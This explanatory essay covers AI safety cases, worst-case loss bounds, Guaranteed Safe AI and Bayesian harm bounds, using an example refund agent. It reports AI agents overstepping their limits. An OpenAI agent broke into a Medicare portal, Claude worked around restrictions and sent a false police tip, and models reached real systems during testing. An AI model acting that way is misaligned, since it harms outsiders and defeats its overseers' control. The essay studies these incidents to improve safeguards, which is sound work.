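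Lists are less reliable when the harm falls on outsiders. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model opened public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that it reached four government systems in all and needed no account or password for the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

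The model's relevant access was that it could send requests to public websites. An analyst who described this as "can look up public health statistics" would have put the possible loss near zero. The stricter rule for agents that run code is to list every address they can reach and assume misuse. That list would have included the portal, along with every other public server. The rule would not have given a figure for the loss, so the correct entry was "no finite bound". The incident also shows how long the halting time can be when nobody is monitoring the agent. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, about eight weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

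Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Claude used an ordinary web form, and a list of the agent's permissions could easily have included this access as "can submit text to any public site". But strangers may act on a false murder tip, so the loss was small partly by luck. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the permission itself.

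A list can also be wrong about the environment an agent runs in. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A list for that environment would have included "no internet access". Trying to load an outside web page from inside it would have exposed the mistake within a minute, which is why the shop's tests include this check.

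### Writing the safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to advanced AI in six steps. The developer defines the system and its setting, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, justifies the assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. The developer then assesses each part alone, and finally how the parts interact. For the shop, the last step would cover forbidden pairs of templates and any extra copies of the agent.

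The shop's top claim could read, "In one incident lasting up to 72 hours, the refund agent cannot cause a loss above $44,800, whatever it outputs. This is below the $50,000 ceiling." Five sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Likeliest flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory: the list covers everything the agent can affect | Lists of tools, keys and recipients, plus a second analyst's search for omissions | A key or an updated connection allows more than its tool needs |
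| Caps: the limits on refunds, emails and templates hold | Test results and the bank's records | Somebody raised a cap for a sale and forgot to lower it |
| Enforcer: every payment and email passes through it, and nothing passes when it fails | Code review, and tests of other routes and of a switched-off enforcer | A second route that nobody tried |
| Halting time: the agent's access ends within 72 hours | An unannounced drill over a holiday weekend | The staff were expecting the drill, or a real theft is harder to notice |
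| Prices: a leaked fragment costs at most $200 and a wrong template $10 | Past claims, legal advice and a review date | One customer's data is far more sensitive than the rest |

A reviewer can then work out how wrong each number would have to be for the total to exceed the ceiling. Refunds and templates account for $32,000 of the total, so the 64 leaked fragments can cost at most $18,000, or $281 each. If the fragments do cost $200 each, a wrong template can cost at most $14.33. The prices therefore need the closest scrutiny, although the tests can't check them.

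The top claim contains no probability, but the shop can still be wrong about a sub-claim. If it is 99% sure of each of the five sub-claims, it can be at least 95% sure that all of them hold, whether or not the errors are related. An honest safety case includes that remaining doubt next to the $44,800.

### Which kind of argument this is

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety argument, illustrating each with a reason a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant (inability), the robber is in jail (control), this robber doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service says the diamond is safe (deference).

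A worst-case loss bound is a control argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as showing that design or configuration prevents a system from exceeding its authorised capabilities. Of the examples Clymer and colleagues give, isolation is the closest to a loss bound. An isolated AI can affect the world only through a few intended channels and can't cause an unacceptable outcome through any of them. Other control arguments rely on monitoring, which makes a large loss less likely but doesn't cap it, because something has to recognise the harm and stop it in time.

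The shop's case also uses the other kinds of argument. The claim that the agent can't break the enforcer is an inability argument about hacking skill, and it weakens as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability because only those arguments had fairly well-established methods. If the shop asks another AI to review the enforcer's code and accepts the verdict, that part of the case is a deference argument. The shop wouldn't have to trust the reviewer if it had a proof that a small, conventional program could check. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make such proofs affordable for much more software.

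Clymer and colleagues rate isolation as practical and potentially very strong, but they doubt that it can scale, because most valuable work requires interacting with the outside world. They also require developers to secure the model's weights. This matters a great deal to a developer whose ceiling covers anything the model might do anywhere, but little to the shop, because a stolen copy of the model couldn't draw on the shop's bank account.

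### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases from the standpoint of older industries. They complain that AI developers write the case only after testing a finished model and finding no problem. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They warn that a case written at the end may become "paper safety", a document that approves what a company has already decided to do.

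The criticism applies less to a loss bound than to a case built on test scores, because someone has to design the caps and the separate payment account before the agent starts work. But a bound can still become paper safety. If the shop raises its daily cap to $15,000 without updating the document, the argument describes a system that no longer exists. Each sub-claim therefore needs a named owner and a list of changes that invalidate it until someone repeats the tests. Clymer and colleagues likewise want auditors to keep checking a case after deployment and revoke approval if its assumptions fail.

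Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, alongside every safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Whatever the merits of risk cases for aircraft, paying an outsider to attack the argument suits a loss bound well, because one reproducible way to lose $50,001 disproves a bound of $50,000.

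### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the AI meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The shop's bound resembles this approach on a small scale. Its specification is that losses stay at or below $50,000, its verifier is some arithmetic plus the evidence for the enforcer, and its world model is E, the set of ways the surroundings may respond. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which is no world model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. The shop's daily cap comes close to level 5, since a working enforcer counts refunds the same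 way whatever customers do. The prices and the halting time, however, depend on people. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the model allow a set of possible actions and checking the specification against each, which is also how E works.

Guaranteed Safe AI could in principle cover harms that a spending cap can't, such as a drug-design system proposing a toxic molecule. But the world model then has to be right about much more. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the consequences of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is really safe with probability at least

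(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a model of how customers react to emails is wrong for one email in 10,000. Over a day's 300 emails, the guarantee holds with at least 97% probability. Over a year's 109,500 emails, that probability falls to about 0.002%.

Later work has focused on this weakness. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research priority but notes that sound world models remain hard to build. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cautions that formal guarantees "are only as good as the model". Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection, replying that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reason to write assumptions down, but a model of the whole economy is still harder to check than a bank's refusal to allow an overdraft.

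Two papers find limits in the verifier instead. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system can describe only so much of what it checks, so some cases contain too much information for it to certify, however much computing power it has. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result in its title. Like the undecidability proofs about access rights and containment, these results still allow a verifier that approves a few simple designs and rejects the rest.

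### The Bayesian harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to do without a single agreed world model. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If an action has at most a 1% chance of doing harm under even the most pessimistic theory, the true chance can't exceed 1%.

Such a committee would forbid nearly everything, so Bengio and colleagues ignore members whose theories fit the evidence badly. They start by giving each theory a weight and update the weights as observations arrive, using Bayes' rule. They then rank the theories by weight. A theory stays on the committee if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is

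true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any remaining theory

Suppose four theories began with equal weights of 25%, and the shop wants to know whether a free-text email is safe to send.

| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Chance that the email does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 3.8%. Theory D drops out at α = 5%, giving a bound of 20%, but stays at α = 1%, giving a bound of 90%. The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, where δ is the chance that the bound ever fails. The 20% bound therefore holds with a probability of just under 80%, and the 90% bound with just under 96%.

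More theories make the trade-off worse. With a million equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, α must be below one in 20 million, so almost any theory that predicts disaster can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as using the weighted average alone. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include the safeguard's excess caution, the amount of computation the weights require, and the risk that an agent will learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

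The bound also requires the true theory to be among the candidate theories from the start. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a later critique, argues that the guarantee is void without it, and that checking for it amounts to checking that the AI understands the world well enough to be safe, which is the original problem. Bengio and colleagues show that, even without the true theory, the weights can concentrate on the theories closest to the truth if observations are independent. But the closest theory may predict ordinary events well and still be wrong about a rare disaster, so the critique is right that the harm bound no longer holds.

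A loss bound has the same weakness, because it fails if the surroundings respond in a way that E leaves out. The weakness is milder because E can consist of a few statements that a tester can try to break, such as "the bank refuses payments that exceed the balance".

The Bayesian method does address free text, for which the shop has no finite loss bound. But it limits only the chance that each action does harm, not the size of each loss or the total. If the shop sent every email whose estimated chance of harm was at most 0.1%, a year's 109,500 emails could include about 110 harmful ones on average, and the method would not limit the loss from each one.
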